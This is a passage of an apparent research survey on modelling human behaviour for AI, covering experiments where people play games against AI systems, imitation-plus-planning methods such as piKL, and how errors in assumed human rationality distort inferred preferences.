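The effect of the labels fits poorly with quantal response equilibrium, in which players know how their opponents behave and a label should add nothing. People had 30 rounds to observe the opponent, yet the label still affected the average price over those rounds. An exploratory analysis suggests that the label changed how often people raised their own bid while already ahead, but had little effect on how often they answered a bid when behind.

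The opponent's actual behaviour mattered too. Facing either AI lowered the median price by about 9 points, whatever the person had read. In the first round, the price was about 75 against an AI and 47 between two people, but by the third or fourth round the price against an AI was the lower of the two. A person's first move against an AI can therefore be a poor guide to how they will play it later.

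### Does a person care what the AI earns?

People sometimes give up money to be fair to each other, but they may not do so for a machine. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which people were less generous across a range of two-player games when they knew that the second player was GPT. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person but cooperated with it less, and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Since they expected the same from both partners, the difference probably lies in what they wanted. If so, a model fitted to games between people would have the wrong reward function for games with an AI, as well as the wrong β.

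Anwar and Georgalos's own experiment shows that this reluctance is not inevitable. They had 234 people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, most of them with GPT-5.2. In each round, both players earn 30 if they cooperate and 17 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 37 and the other player earns nothing. After each round, the game continues with probability 0.8, so it lasts five rounds on average.

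Without chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49 per cent of rounds. When they could chat before the first round, they cooperated in 84 per cent, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. The AI nearly always opened by cooperating, and its play mostly resembled tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, someone who always cooperates earns an average of 150 points per game, while someone who always defects earns 105 (37 in the first round, then an average of four rounds at 17). An estimated 40 per cent of people always defected when they couldn't chat, but almost nobody did when they could. The payoffs were the same, so the chat probably changed what people expected of the AI.

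Among people who could chat before every round, those playing with the AI cooperated about 8 points more than those playing with a human partner. The gap is borderline significant, and the two groups also differed in other ways. Those with the AI played at Lancaster and had 120 seconds to chat, while those with a human partner played at Birmingham and had 40. The group that played with the AI without chat was also at Birmingham, but a difference between student populations is unlikely to explain why cooperation with the AI was 35 points higher with chat. No human pairs played without chat, so the experiment can't show whether people who can't chat are more reluctant to cooperate with an AI than with a human.

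The estimated strategies also differ. With a human partner, 40 per cent of people played tit-for-tat and 15 per cent always cooperated. With the AI, nobody played tit-for-tat and 40 per cent always cooperated. These shares are uncertain because the two strategies look identical until the partner defects, and the AI rarely defected first.

### Cooking with a partner that expects perfection

An AI that expects perfect play loses nothing when its opponent errs in a competitive game, but when the two share a payoff, a mistake hurts both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive one, the AI expects to earn 3 but gets 7 because the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, the AI makes the move that would earn 8 with a perfect partner, but the person makes a mistake and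 they get 1, the worst possible result.

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. They recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchen layouts and trained a neural network to imitate the players in half of the recordings. They trained one AI cook with this imitator, and others with copies of themselves or with a population of AI cooks. A second imitator, trained on the remaining recordings, took the place of people in the tests.

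The AI cooks that had trained only with other AIs did very well with each other but far worse with the human stand-in. In one kitchen, one of these cooks used only the top pot and waited there while its partner filled the bottom one. The cook that had trained with the model that imitated people learned to use both pots.

When 60 people replaced the simulated partner, the AI cook trained with a model that imitates people scored higher than the other AI cooks in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real people learn to work around a rigid partner, which the imitation model could not do.

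The imitator was useful as a practice partner even though it predicted these people less well than it predicted the stand-in. It was less useful to an AI that planned ahead assuming its partner would behave exactly like the imitator. That AI got stuck in loops when the stand-in behaved differently. Tests with simulated partners can also miss problems that real people would reveal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how Overcooked imitators and recorded players divided the cooking and delivery, and found that the imitators reproduced only part of the range seen in the human players.

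### Adding planning to imitation

A model that imitates recorded human play copies people's mistakes but may not capture their goals. If a small error takes it into a situation that the recordings don't cover, it has little to guide it and makes further errors. A reward-maximising model, by contrast, is good at achieving the goal but doesn't play the way people do.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined the two in a method called piKL. It looks for the policy that earns the most reward after subtracting a penalty for departing from the imitator. If the imitator gives action a probability p₀(a), and the action is worth Q(a), the result is

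$$\pi(a)\propto p_0(a)\,e^{\beta Q(a)}$$

This is Ortega and Braun's formula for a person with habits, except that the habits now come from recordings. Suppose the imitator gives one move a probability of 80 per cent and another 20 per cent, but the second is better by 2. At β = 0, piKL copies the imitator and picks the better move 20 per cent of the time. At β = 1 it does so 65 per cent of the time, and as β goes to infinity it always does. If p₀ is uniform and every player follows the formula, the result is a QRE. (In chess, Go and Minecraft, piKL uses a tree search that measures the departure slightly differently, so the formula is only approximate there.)

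Planning made the predictions slightly better in chess and Go. For chess players rated around 1900, it raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent. For players rated around 1100, the gain was 0.2 percentage points, perhaps because stronger players plan further ahead. In the strategy game Diplomacy, piKL predicted people as accurately as the imitator while scoring 1.4 times as much. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses a range of penalties to represent players of different skill, all based on the same imitator to keep their play close to human conventions.

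### Eight simulated builders

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models in their Minecraft building game. Two of them, described in the first section, learned only to maximise reward. One approximated a perfectly rational builder and the other a Boltzmann-rational one. Three more were imitators, one trained on recordings of people building alone, one on recordings of people building with a human assistant, and one on both. The last three each applied piKL to one of these imitators.

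The table compares the two reward-based models with the imitator and the piKL model that used all the recordings. The middle column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities each model assigned to a person's actual next action when she built alone. I calculated these means from the reported scores.

| Builder | Probability of the person's action | House finished after five minutes |
|---|---|---|
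| Boltzmann-rational | 0.0005% | 96% |
| Perfectly rational | 0.1% | 97% |
| Imitator | 15% | 17% |
| piKL | 14% | 44% |
| People | – | 42% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all eight. The assistants trained with the reward-based models did worst, and those trained with piKL did best overall. As in Milli and Dragan's experiment, the model that predicted people best was not the most useful one. The imitator predicted people slightly better than piKL did, but it built much more slowly than people do, which may have made it a worse practice partner.

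These results are stronger evidence against near-perfect rationality than against Boltzmann-rationality in general. The Boltzmann-rational builder worked almost as fast as the perfectly rational one, so its β must have been very high. A lower β would have slowed it down, but probably by making it place blocks at random, and people don't fall behind that way. The tests also favoured models based on data, because six of the eight simulated partners came from the same 18 recordings of five people.

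The piKL builder plans as if its assistant will do nothing, much like the literal person in the section on levels of reasoning. Any teaching in the builder's behaviour therefore has to come from the imitator, which learned partly from people working with a human assistant.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant trained with piKL on 16 real users. After a practice round, each user built the same house alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. Users rated the piKL-trained assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the piKL-trained assistant than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections, removing similar blocks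 after a user broke one or two wrong ones.

The study shows that an assistant trained with a simulated person can help real people. It doesn't show that piKL was the best choice of simulated person, because users never tried an assistant trained with any of the other seven. The Overcooked experiment made that kind of comparison with real people, but it didn't include a piKL model.

### Can a language model stand in for the person?

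Recording people is slow, so Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots through assistance games in which a language model plays the user. The model might first be trained further on real conversations. This approach would work only if the model reacted to the assistant roughly as people do.

Teo tested Qwen 2.5, a family of older open models, in the guessing game and a public goods game. In the public goods game, four players receive 20 tokens each in every round, for ten rounds, and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays every player 0.4 tokens, so contributing benefits the group but loses the contributor money. People start by contributing about half their tokens, then contribute 0.91 tokens less each round. The models' contributions rose on average at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round.

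Teo concludes that the models choose a level of reasoning to suit the type of game and keep to it, without revising their beliefs between rounds. The best evidence comes from the largest model, which contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, but nearly always contributed its usual amount when the prompt announced the final round. People cut their contributions somewhat in the last round.

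The missing decline is weaker evidence, because four identical players who each match what the others gave last time will keep contributions level even though they update their beliefs every round. Human groups mix generous people with free-riders, so the generous ones have low contributions to react to. When Teo told the largest model what the others would contribute on average, it raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in that average, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7.

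Teo's claim that a model's size sets its level is also doubtful. In the guessing game, larger models guessed lower only after Teo set aside two of the six sizes, and the remaining four would fall in that order by chance one time in 24. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every setting, which is two steps down from 100 but less than one step down from 50.

A clearer problem is that each model's guesses cluster at one or two numbers, while people's are spread out. Making the model's output more random widens the cluster but doesn't add the other kinds of player. Pooling models with different settings came closer to the human spread. The relative spread was 0.179 for the pooled models, 0.109 for a single configuration and 0.200 for people. This fits the previous section, where mixed groups of language-model agents succeeded by imitating people with different styles of reasoning.

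Other experiments find that language models make poor substitutes for people. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, had five small open models play 100 rounds, and none matched the human rate of cooperation with either fixed or changing partners. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, found that models use human rules of thumb, such as changing their move based on the last result, but apply them more rigidly than people do and respond less when the game changes.

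Stronger models might not be better stand-ins for people. Teo cites a 2026 comparison of 25 models in which many did defect in the final round, so the failure to look ahead may be limited to smaller models. But models that guess 18 where people guess 37 are too strategic to represent them. Further training on human data could help, but it wasn't enough in the auction experiment. The AI trained to imitate people had learned from 206 human pairs, but when it played real people, both sides finished with a profit much less often than in human pairs. Both sides had profited in only 28 of the recorded pairs, which Ferraz and Houf consider too few for the AI to learn how they did it.

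## How wrong do inferred preferences become when the human model is wrong?

Suppose a walker reaches a fork with a snack stall three steps to the left, worth 1 to her, and a viewpoint six steps to the right, worth 4. She looks only four steps ahead, so she never considers the viewpoint and turns left every time. An AI watching her knows the stall's value and considers the viewpoint equally likely to be worth 4, 1 or −2 to her. If it models her as Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and unlimited foresight, the probability of a left turn is 0.05, 0.5 or 0.95, respectively. After five walks, the AI is 96 per cent sure that she dislikes the viewpoint, and it gives the true value, 4, a probability of about one in 3.4 million. An AI that knew how far ahead she looks would have learned nothing about the viewpoint, because she would turn left whatever it was worth.

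Chan and colleagues describe a similar walker in a gridworld. They score an AI's inference by its log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the AI gives to the true reward function. A perfect inference scores 0. In the example above, the AI that assumes softmax scores 15.0, while an AI that ignored her and kept its prior would score 1.1.

### When a bias is good evidence

A bias can also reveal preferences that perfect play would hide. A far-sighted walker goes to the viewpoint whether the stall is worth 1 or 0 to her, so an observer can't infer from her route whether she values the stall. A short-sighted walker heads for the stall only if she likes what it sells.

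Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small random decision problems and gave the AI the correct model of each. For every kind except a distorted perception of gains and losses, the AI learned more at some strength of the bias than it did from a perfectly rational person. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four candidate reward functions, and the AI's log loss was 1.383, barely below the 1.386 it would have scored by keeping its prior. Among drivers who planned three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake, and the log loss fell to 0.69.

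The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When the AI assumed softmax with β = 10, the damage was far greater than any difference between the biases, and keeping the prior could be better than making the inference. An approximate model of the bias often did much better than softmax, such as one with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, or one that treated a person with a fixed planning horizon as someone who discounts the future too heavily.

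All of these people were simulated, since nobody has access to a real person's true reward function. Setting β = 10 probably also made softmax look worse than it had to.

### Too high a β, or too low

Suppose one of two options is better for a person by 1, the AI doesn't know which, and her true β is 1. The AI sees her choose once. Its average log loss depends on the β it assumes:

| Assumed β | Average log loss |
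|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 2.69 |

An AI that assumes too low a β learns less than it could, but at worst it keeps its prior. An AI that assumes too high a β gives the person's mistakes too much weight and can do worse than its prior by any amount. At an assumed β of 3, it is 95 per cent sure after one choice. If it asks for guidance only when it is less than 90 per cent sure, it will stop asking too early.

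Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulated gridworlds and recommend erring towards a low β. They also argue that a low β does no harm when the person is perfectly rational, because the true reward function still fits her choices best, but a false one can fit them better. Suppose three options are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 to her, and she picks the first. With an assumed β of 1, her choice has probability 0.44 under these true values but 0.58 if the second option is also worth 0. An AI that assumes too low a β will therefore tend to exaggerate her preferences, though this is usually a milder fault than reversing them.

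Ghosal and colleagues suggest estimating β by giving people a known goal and watching how well they pursue it. This can help even when people's errors are not random. Suppose the walker is given a set of known goals, each worth 3 more than the alternative, and three quarters of them are nearby. She reaches every nearby goal and misses every distant one. The β that fits her 75 per cent success rate is about 0.37. With this β, her five left turns at the fork give the AI a log loss of 5.6 instead of 15.0. That is still worse than keeping the prior, because the fitted β only slows the AI's drift towards the wrong conclusion.

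In the simulations, a fitted β gave better results than a default of 1 for short-sighted people and for people who care mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not for people who overestimate their chances of a good outcome. The best-fitting β for short-sighted people was about the same whatever the reward function, so a β learned from one goal could be used for another. It varied much more for optimists, and some were so optimistic that no reward function made a softmax model behave as they did. Even for short-sighted people, an AI that knew the bias often did much better than one with a fitted β.

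### A small error in the model

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examine whether a nearly correct human model causes only small errors in the inferred preferences. They give two answers, both for an AI that picks the single reward parameter θ under which its model best fits the data.

When actions can take any value on a continuous scale, a slightly wrong human model can lead to a large error in the inferred preferences. For any model and any set of observed actions, Hong and colleagues construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose inferred θ has a squared error more than half the largest possible. In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and prefers low numbers when θ is near 0 and high numbers when it is near 1. Her θ is near 0, but she greatly overvalues a tiny interval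 around 1. If the only action the AI observes falls in that interval, it infers that θ is near 1.

The interval must be so narrow that she almost never chooses a number in it, since otherwise the model would be visibly wrong. The data in the example are therefore very unlikely to occur. People do favour particular numbers, such as round ones, but they pick them often, so a model that missed this would not be nearly correct.

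The second answer is a guarantee. Let θ* be the true parameter and θ̃ the one the AI infers. Then, on average over data sets,

$$E\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's prediction for θ*, averaged over the situations she encounters. Two conditions apply. One parameter must fit the data best under the true model, and both the person's behaviour and the AI's model must be strongly log-concave in θ. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least c. It therefore has at most one peak.

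With unlimited data, it is enough for the AI's model to be log-concave. This is convenient because a designer can check the model but not the person. Log-concavity implies that moving from θ* to the best-fitting θ̃ improves the model's average fit by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. But no model can fit the person's choices better than her true choice probabilities do, so the improvement is at most D.

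One example is a single choice between two options whose values differ by θ, with β = 1. If the AI considers values of θ from −2 to 2, c is about 0.105 and the factor 2/c is 19. If θ is really 1, the model predicts that the person will pick the better option 73 per cent of the time. If she picks it only 70 per cent of the time, the guarantee limits the error in θ to 0.21, and the actual error is 0.15. If the AI considers values from −5 to 5, the factor rises to about 300, because near-certain choices give little information about the size of the difference.

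The guarantee can be too loose to use for specific biases. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on D for a person who misjudges how her actions affect the world. In their gridworlds, with five actions, a reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, this limit is 75,000 times her misjudgement, but the squared error in θ can't exceed 9.

Their experiments are more encouraging than these limits. The reward error shrank along with the model error for several simulated biases. It also shrank in a test based on ten people who had played a game of landing a spacecraft. They trained a network to imitate these players, then moved the AI's model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitator. But the AI had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, and its model was moving directly towards the correct model of the players. A designer who improves a model in some respects but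 not others has less reason to expect the reward error to shrink.

### Do the conditions hold in a game?

Both conditions can easily fail when the value of a person's choice depends on what someone else will do. Suppose she can write a report herself, which is worth 6 to her, or delegate it to an AI that she expects to know which of two styles she prefers. The formal style is worth θ to her and the informal one 10 − θ, so delegating is worth the larger of the two. With β = 1, she delegates 98 per cent of the time if θ is 0 or 10, but only 27 per cent of the time if it is 5. If she delegates often, the AI can tell that she has a strong preference but not which style she prefers, and its likelihood has two peaks. (Hong and colleagues give a navigation example with the same shape.)

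A tiny error can then determine which peak the AI chooses. Suppose θ is 10 and she thinks the AI is slightly worse at the informal style, so she takes 0.1 off its value. The AI's model instead takes 0.1 off the formal style. She delegates 98.2 per cent of the time, while the model predicts 98.0 per cent at θ = 10 and 98.2 per cent at θ = 0. An AI that picks the best fit will therefore, with enough data, conclude that she wants the informal style. An AI that kept probabilities for both would stay undecided for thousands of choices, and would do better to ask her.

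The likelihood can also be completely flat. When a person plays Row in the matching pennies game against an AI that plays Column and never errs, she plays Up half the time in equilibrium whatever her prize is, so her own choices fit every value of the prize equally well.

An error about one player can also distort what the AI infers about the other. Suppose Row's prize is 9 and both players follow logit QRE with β = 1, so that Column plays Left 31 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes Nash equilibrium expects Column to play Left with probability 1/(X + 1), where X is Row's prize, and so concludes that the prize is about 2.2. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) warns that when an AI infers payoffs by requiring exact equilibrium, even small disturbances can produce degenerate estimates. It proposes choosing the payoffs under which the players could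 gain least by changing their actions, which allows for play that is only close to equilibrium.

### Which errors can a model tolerate?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because a reward function with tiny values and its exact negative are close by that measure but rank every pair of policies in opposite ways. They instead use a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies identically, 1 when the rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 when the two are unrelated.

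They then give an exact condition for a model such as softmax to tolerate a mismatch. Let f(R) be the behaviour the model predicts for someone with reward function R, and g(R) how such a person really behaves. The inferred reward function is always within a distance ε of the true one if and only if

$$g(R)=f(t(R))\quad\text{for every } R$$

for some function t that never moves a reward function by more than ε. In other words, she must behave exactly as the model predicts for someone with slightly different preferences. The short-sighted walker doesn't, because the model can explain her only as someone who values the viewpoint much less than she does.

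Many errors that look harmless fail this condition. Under softmax with β = 1, a person who prefers the left option by 0.01 picks it 50.25 per cent of the time, and one who prefers the right option by 0.01 picks left 49.75 per cent of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the choice frequency can therefore reverse the inferred preference. If the person is nearly indifferent, the reversal matters little, and the distance that Skalse and Abate use exaggerates the problem because it ignores how strong a preference is. But the person may be choosing almost at random because the decision is hard, in which case the same frequencies could result from a large difference in value.

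Skalse and Abate also prove that no error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe, and that the same holds for errors about how actions affect the world. Suppose an AI assumes that a person's discount factor is 0.9, meaning that she values a reward one step later at 0.9 of its size. Under this assumption, adding 900 to the first step of a route and subtracting 1,000 from the second doesn't change the route's total value, so the AI can't tell from her behaviour whether her reward function includes these two changes. If her true discount factor is 0.95, the changes are together worth −50 to her, which could outweigh everything else she cares about. A smaller error in the discount factor has the same effect if the numbers are larger.

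Hong and colleagues nevertheless proved that the harm from a wrong discount factor shrinks with the size of the mistake. The two results are compatible because they allow different reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that one parameter fits best, while Skalse and Abate's theorem allows any reward function, including one that assigns 900 to one step and −1,000 to the next. An AI that considers only how much the walker likes stalls and viewpoints can't make this mistake. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidate reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, but only if the person's true reward function is among them.

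A wrong β, by contrast, is harmless by their measure. If the AI assumes twice the true β, it infers rewards half as large but still ranks all policies correctly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) makes the same point, provided that the AI's candidate reward functions include the rescaled one. It also proves that if a nearby reward function explains a person's behaviour, the inferred one carries over to new environments about as well as the person does.

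This is consistent with the warning about overestimating β, which applies to an AI that has seen only a few choices and can't rescale the rewards it considers. But this result assumes that β is the same for every choice. Suppose a person has a β of 2 on easy choices and 0.5 on hard ones, and the AI assumes 1 for both. It will infer preferences that are twice as strong as her real ones from the easy choices, and half as strong from the hard ones. A preference she shows in a hard choice can then look half as strong as one she shows in an easy choice, when it is really twice as strong.

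As Milli and Dragan's experiment showed, better predictions of behaviour don't guarantee better inferences about preferences. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) fitted a QRE to simulated play with one of five payoff features missing from the model, and the predictions stayed close to the true behaviour. But the paper compared the inferred payoffs with the best approximation that the other four features allow, so the comparison leaves out whatever the missing feature was worth. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that errors in inferred preferences matter when the goal is to find out what someone wants, but not when it is only to imitate her.

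### Options the person never had

An AI can correctly model how a person chooses and still be wrong about which options she was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper pack. Suppose an AI assumes she saw both packs and compares two hypotheses, that she values the flashy pack 1 unit more than the cheap one and that she values it 1 unit less. With β = 1, ten purchases give odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis. The purchases should not have changed the odds at all, because she didn't know the cheaper pack was an option.

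Freedman and colleagues simulated several ways in which the assumed options can differ from the real ones. The results were worst when the AI wrongly assumed that the best option was available and also left out some of the person's real options. Suppose the person can choose only between routes that cross three or four patches of lava, and she takes the one with three. If the AI assumes that she could have crossed none, one or three, her route appears to be the one with the most lava. With β = 1, and a patch worth either 1 or −1 to her, the odds are 24 to 1 that she likes lava. With the correct options, they would be 2.7 to 1 that she dislikes it. If the AI assumes that she could have crossed none, one, three or four, the odds that she likes lava fall to 7.4 to 1, so the inference is still wrong but less confident.

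In the simulations, the average loss from this kind of error was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the AI's list included every real option plus the imaginary best one. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err towards a longer list. Each average comes from only 24 randomly generated cases, and a few very bad cases dominate the larger average, but the lava example shows why erring towards a longer list is sensible.

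They also found that one kind of error does no harm on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from the true list of options as from the assumed one, and each list is equally likely to be the true one. Then if mistaking one list for the other does harm, the reverse mistake does equal good. Real mistakes are unlikely to be so balanced, because designers can easily overlook what a person doesn't know or notice, and then tend to assume she has more options than she does.

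### People who are still learning

Someone new to a task makes mistakes that she later stops making. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study what an AI can infer about her preferences while she is still learning. If the AI assumes only that her average shortfall from the best option shrinks to zero, it can do almost as well as she does by copying her most recent choice. But it can't learn how much better one option is than another, since many different sets of values for the options would lead her to the same final choice.

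If the AI instead assumes that she chooses by softmax and that her estimates of the values converge to the truth, it can recover the values from how often she has chosen each option, provided it also knows β and the sum of the values. This stronger conclusion depends on the model of the person, so an AI with the wrong model will also be wrong about how much she cares.

### When the AI acts on its mistake

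In a game the AI also acts, and its actions can hide its mistakes. If it wrongly thinks the walker dislikes viewpoints, it will plan routes that avoid them, so she never gets the chance to show that she likes them. Game theorists call a stable situation of this kind a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs fit everything that player observes but may be wrong about everything else. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies players who know that their beliefs about others may be misspecified and dislike the risk, so they don't just choose the best action for a single belief.

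Acting on a wrong reward function also magnifies the error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses language models trained on people's preferences, where the learned reward depends partly on an answer's true quality and partly on something irrelevant, such as its length. Suppose one answer is acceptable to 90 per cent of users and another to 30 per cent, but the second is longer, and their learned rewards are 0.54 and 0.58. Before training on this reward, the model gives each answer half the time and satisfies 60 per cent of users. That share falls to 54 per cent if mild training makes the second answer 1.5 times as likely as the first, and to 31 per cent if stronger training makes it 55 times as likely.

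A wrong human model can also lead the AI to ask the wrong questions. Ghosal and colleagues compared demonstrations, where a person shows the whole task, with comparisons, where she picks the better of two examples. The AI learns more from demonstrations when she is accurate, because she is choosing from many possible paths, and more from comparisons when she is noisy. In a study with seven people and deliberately slippery controls, an AI that assumed β = 1 for both kinds of question learned less than one that had estimated β separately for each. The estimates helped most when the AI could decide what to ask.

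The person may react to being misunderstood. The walker might go out of her way to visit a viewpoint just to correct the AI, and what the AI learns from this depends on whether it expects her to teach it. She might also give up and let the AI choose the route, which it could take as agreement.

If the AI commits to a plan before the person moves, the plan may depend on exactly how she will respond. In the Confidence Game, a user would pay for a first trial of the AI only if the fee was below 0.5. An AI that is sure of this figure will charge 0.49, and will lose the user if her real limit is 0.48. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) finds the same problem in security games, where a defender assigns protection first and an attacker then picks a target. Plans designed for a perfectly rational attacker could fail badly if the defender slightly misjudged the attacker's payoffs, while plans designed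 for a softmax attacker performed much better. The attackers were simulated and did not learn.

Good results don't prove that the AI's model is right, either. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) shows that players with a wrong model can earn more than players with the correct one, because others adapt to them. Suppose two cars merge into one lane. A driver gets 3 for going while the other waits, 1 for waiting, and 0 if both go. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each driver goes with probability two thirds and earns 1 on average. A self-driving car that wrongly believes it should always go will earn 3 once people learn to wait for it. If it infers people's preferences only from how often they give way, it will conclude that they don't mind waiting.

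## Can behaviour alone reveal both preferences and rationality?

Since a wrong model of a person leads to wrong conclusions about her preferences, an AI might try to learn the model from her behaviour too. To do this, it needs an assumption that it can't get from the behaviour itself. If the AI already knows that she is Boltzmann-rational, the remaining ambiguity is often harmless. But if it knows nothing about how she chooses, it can't tell even from unlimited data whether she wants something or its exact opposite.

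### Twice the stakes, half the β

Softmax choice probabilities depend only on the product of the rationality parameter β and utility. Someone who picks tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time may have a β of 1 and value tea 1 unit more, or a β of 0.1 and value it 10 units more. Observing more of their choices can't distinguish the two cases. The same is true in a QRE, where doubling all of one player's payoffs and halving that player's β changes neither player's probabilities. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* therefore treats the payoffs as unidentifiable when β is unknown, unless the modeller fixes their overall size.

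Doubling every utility and halving the rationality parameter β leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so behaviour alone can't reveal the scale of either. This doesn't affect an AI that only ranks options for one person, since their order stays the same. It doesn't affect the off-switch rule either, in which the AI waits if β exceeds 2|μ|/σ². Doubling every utility doubles μ and σ, which halves the limit, and β halves too, so the AI's decision stays the same.

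The scale of her utility matters when the AI has to compare it with something measured separately. Suppose an AI is 90 per cent sure which of two options she prefers, and her past choices show that β times the difference in value is 2. A reliable answer from her would prevent a mistake one time in ten. If her β is 1, the difference is 2 and asking gains 0.2 on average. If her β is 2, the difference is 1 and asking gains 0.1. If the designer has set the penalty for asking at 0.15, the AI should ask only in the first case, although her behaviour is the same in both. The problem disappears if the AI has also seen her choose whether to accept interruptions, since those choices put the penalty on the same scale as the benefit.

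Comparisons between people raise the same difficulty. Suppose Ann picks tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time, Bob picks coffee over tea 88 per cent of the time, and an AI can make only one pot for both of them. If they have the same β, Bob's preference is twice as strong as Ann's, and coffee gives the higher total utility. If Bob's β is four times Ann's, his preference is half as strong as hers, and the AI should make tea.

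### When the AI knows how she chooses

Fixing β and the discount factor still leaves many reward functions that predict the same behaviour. Under softmax, a person's choices reveal only the differences between the values of her actions in each state, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, so anything that shifts all of those values equally is invisible. *Potential shaping* does exactly this. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

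$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Let γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 5 in a park and 0 everywhere else. Entering the park now earns a walker 4.5 more, and leaving it one step later costs her 5, which is worth 4.5 when she enters. The two changes cancel, so an observer can't tell whether she loves arriving in parks and hates leaving them or is indifferent to both. More data from the same environment won't help, because, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out, this ambiguity remains however rich the data are.

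Skalse and Abate work out exactly what else behaviour leaves ambiguous about a person's reward function. If the reward can depend on an action's outcome, the AI can learn only the average reward over the possible outcomes. Neither this ambiguity nor the one from shaping affects how the reward function ranks policies, so for a Boltzmann-rational person both are harmless as long as the environment stays the same. A perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals less. If she always orders soup, the AI can't tell whether she would prefer fish or salad when the soup runs out. A Boltzmann-rational diner sometimes orders fish and sometimes salad, and she orders the one she prefers more often.

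Large systems can work well despite this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model with 360 million parameters that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Both the data and the recommendations concerned choices of route.

An assistant, however, usually changes what follows from a person's actions. Suppose she takes the coach as often as a train that is worth 1 to her, and the coach is late half the time. The coach must then be worth 1 on average. It could be worth 2 when punctual and 0 when late, or the reverse if she likes the extra time to read. The difference matters if an AI can book her a coach that is always punctual. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in how actions affect the world, however small, some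 reward functions that fit the old behaviour disagree with each other about the new situation as much as their measure allows. Like their results on misspecification, this result includes even very strange reward functions as candidates.

Observing her in a second environment can help. If she had also chosen between the train and a coach that was late only one time in ten, her choices would show which outcome she prefers. Rawat and Rust note that two sufficiently different environments can identify a reward function up to a constant, provided the observer knows how the person chooses and how both environments work.

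### What impatience hides

A known bias can make the ambiguity worse. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Her reward is −1 for joining, −16 for exercising one step later, and 30 for the benefit one step after that. She discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward that is t steps away by 1 + t. Before she joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 to her. After she joins, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. If she does not foresee this change, she joins but then does not exercise.

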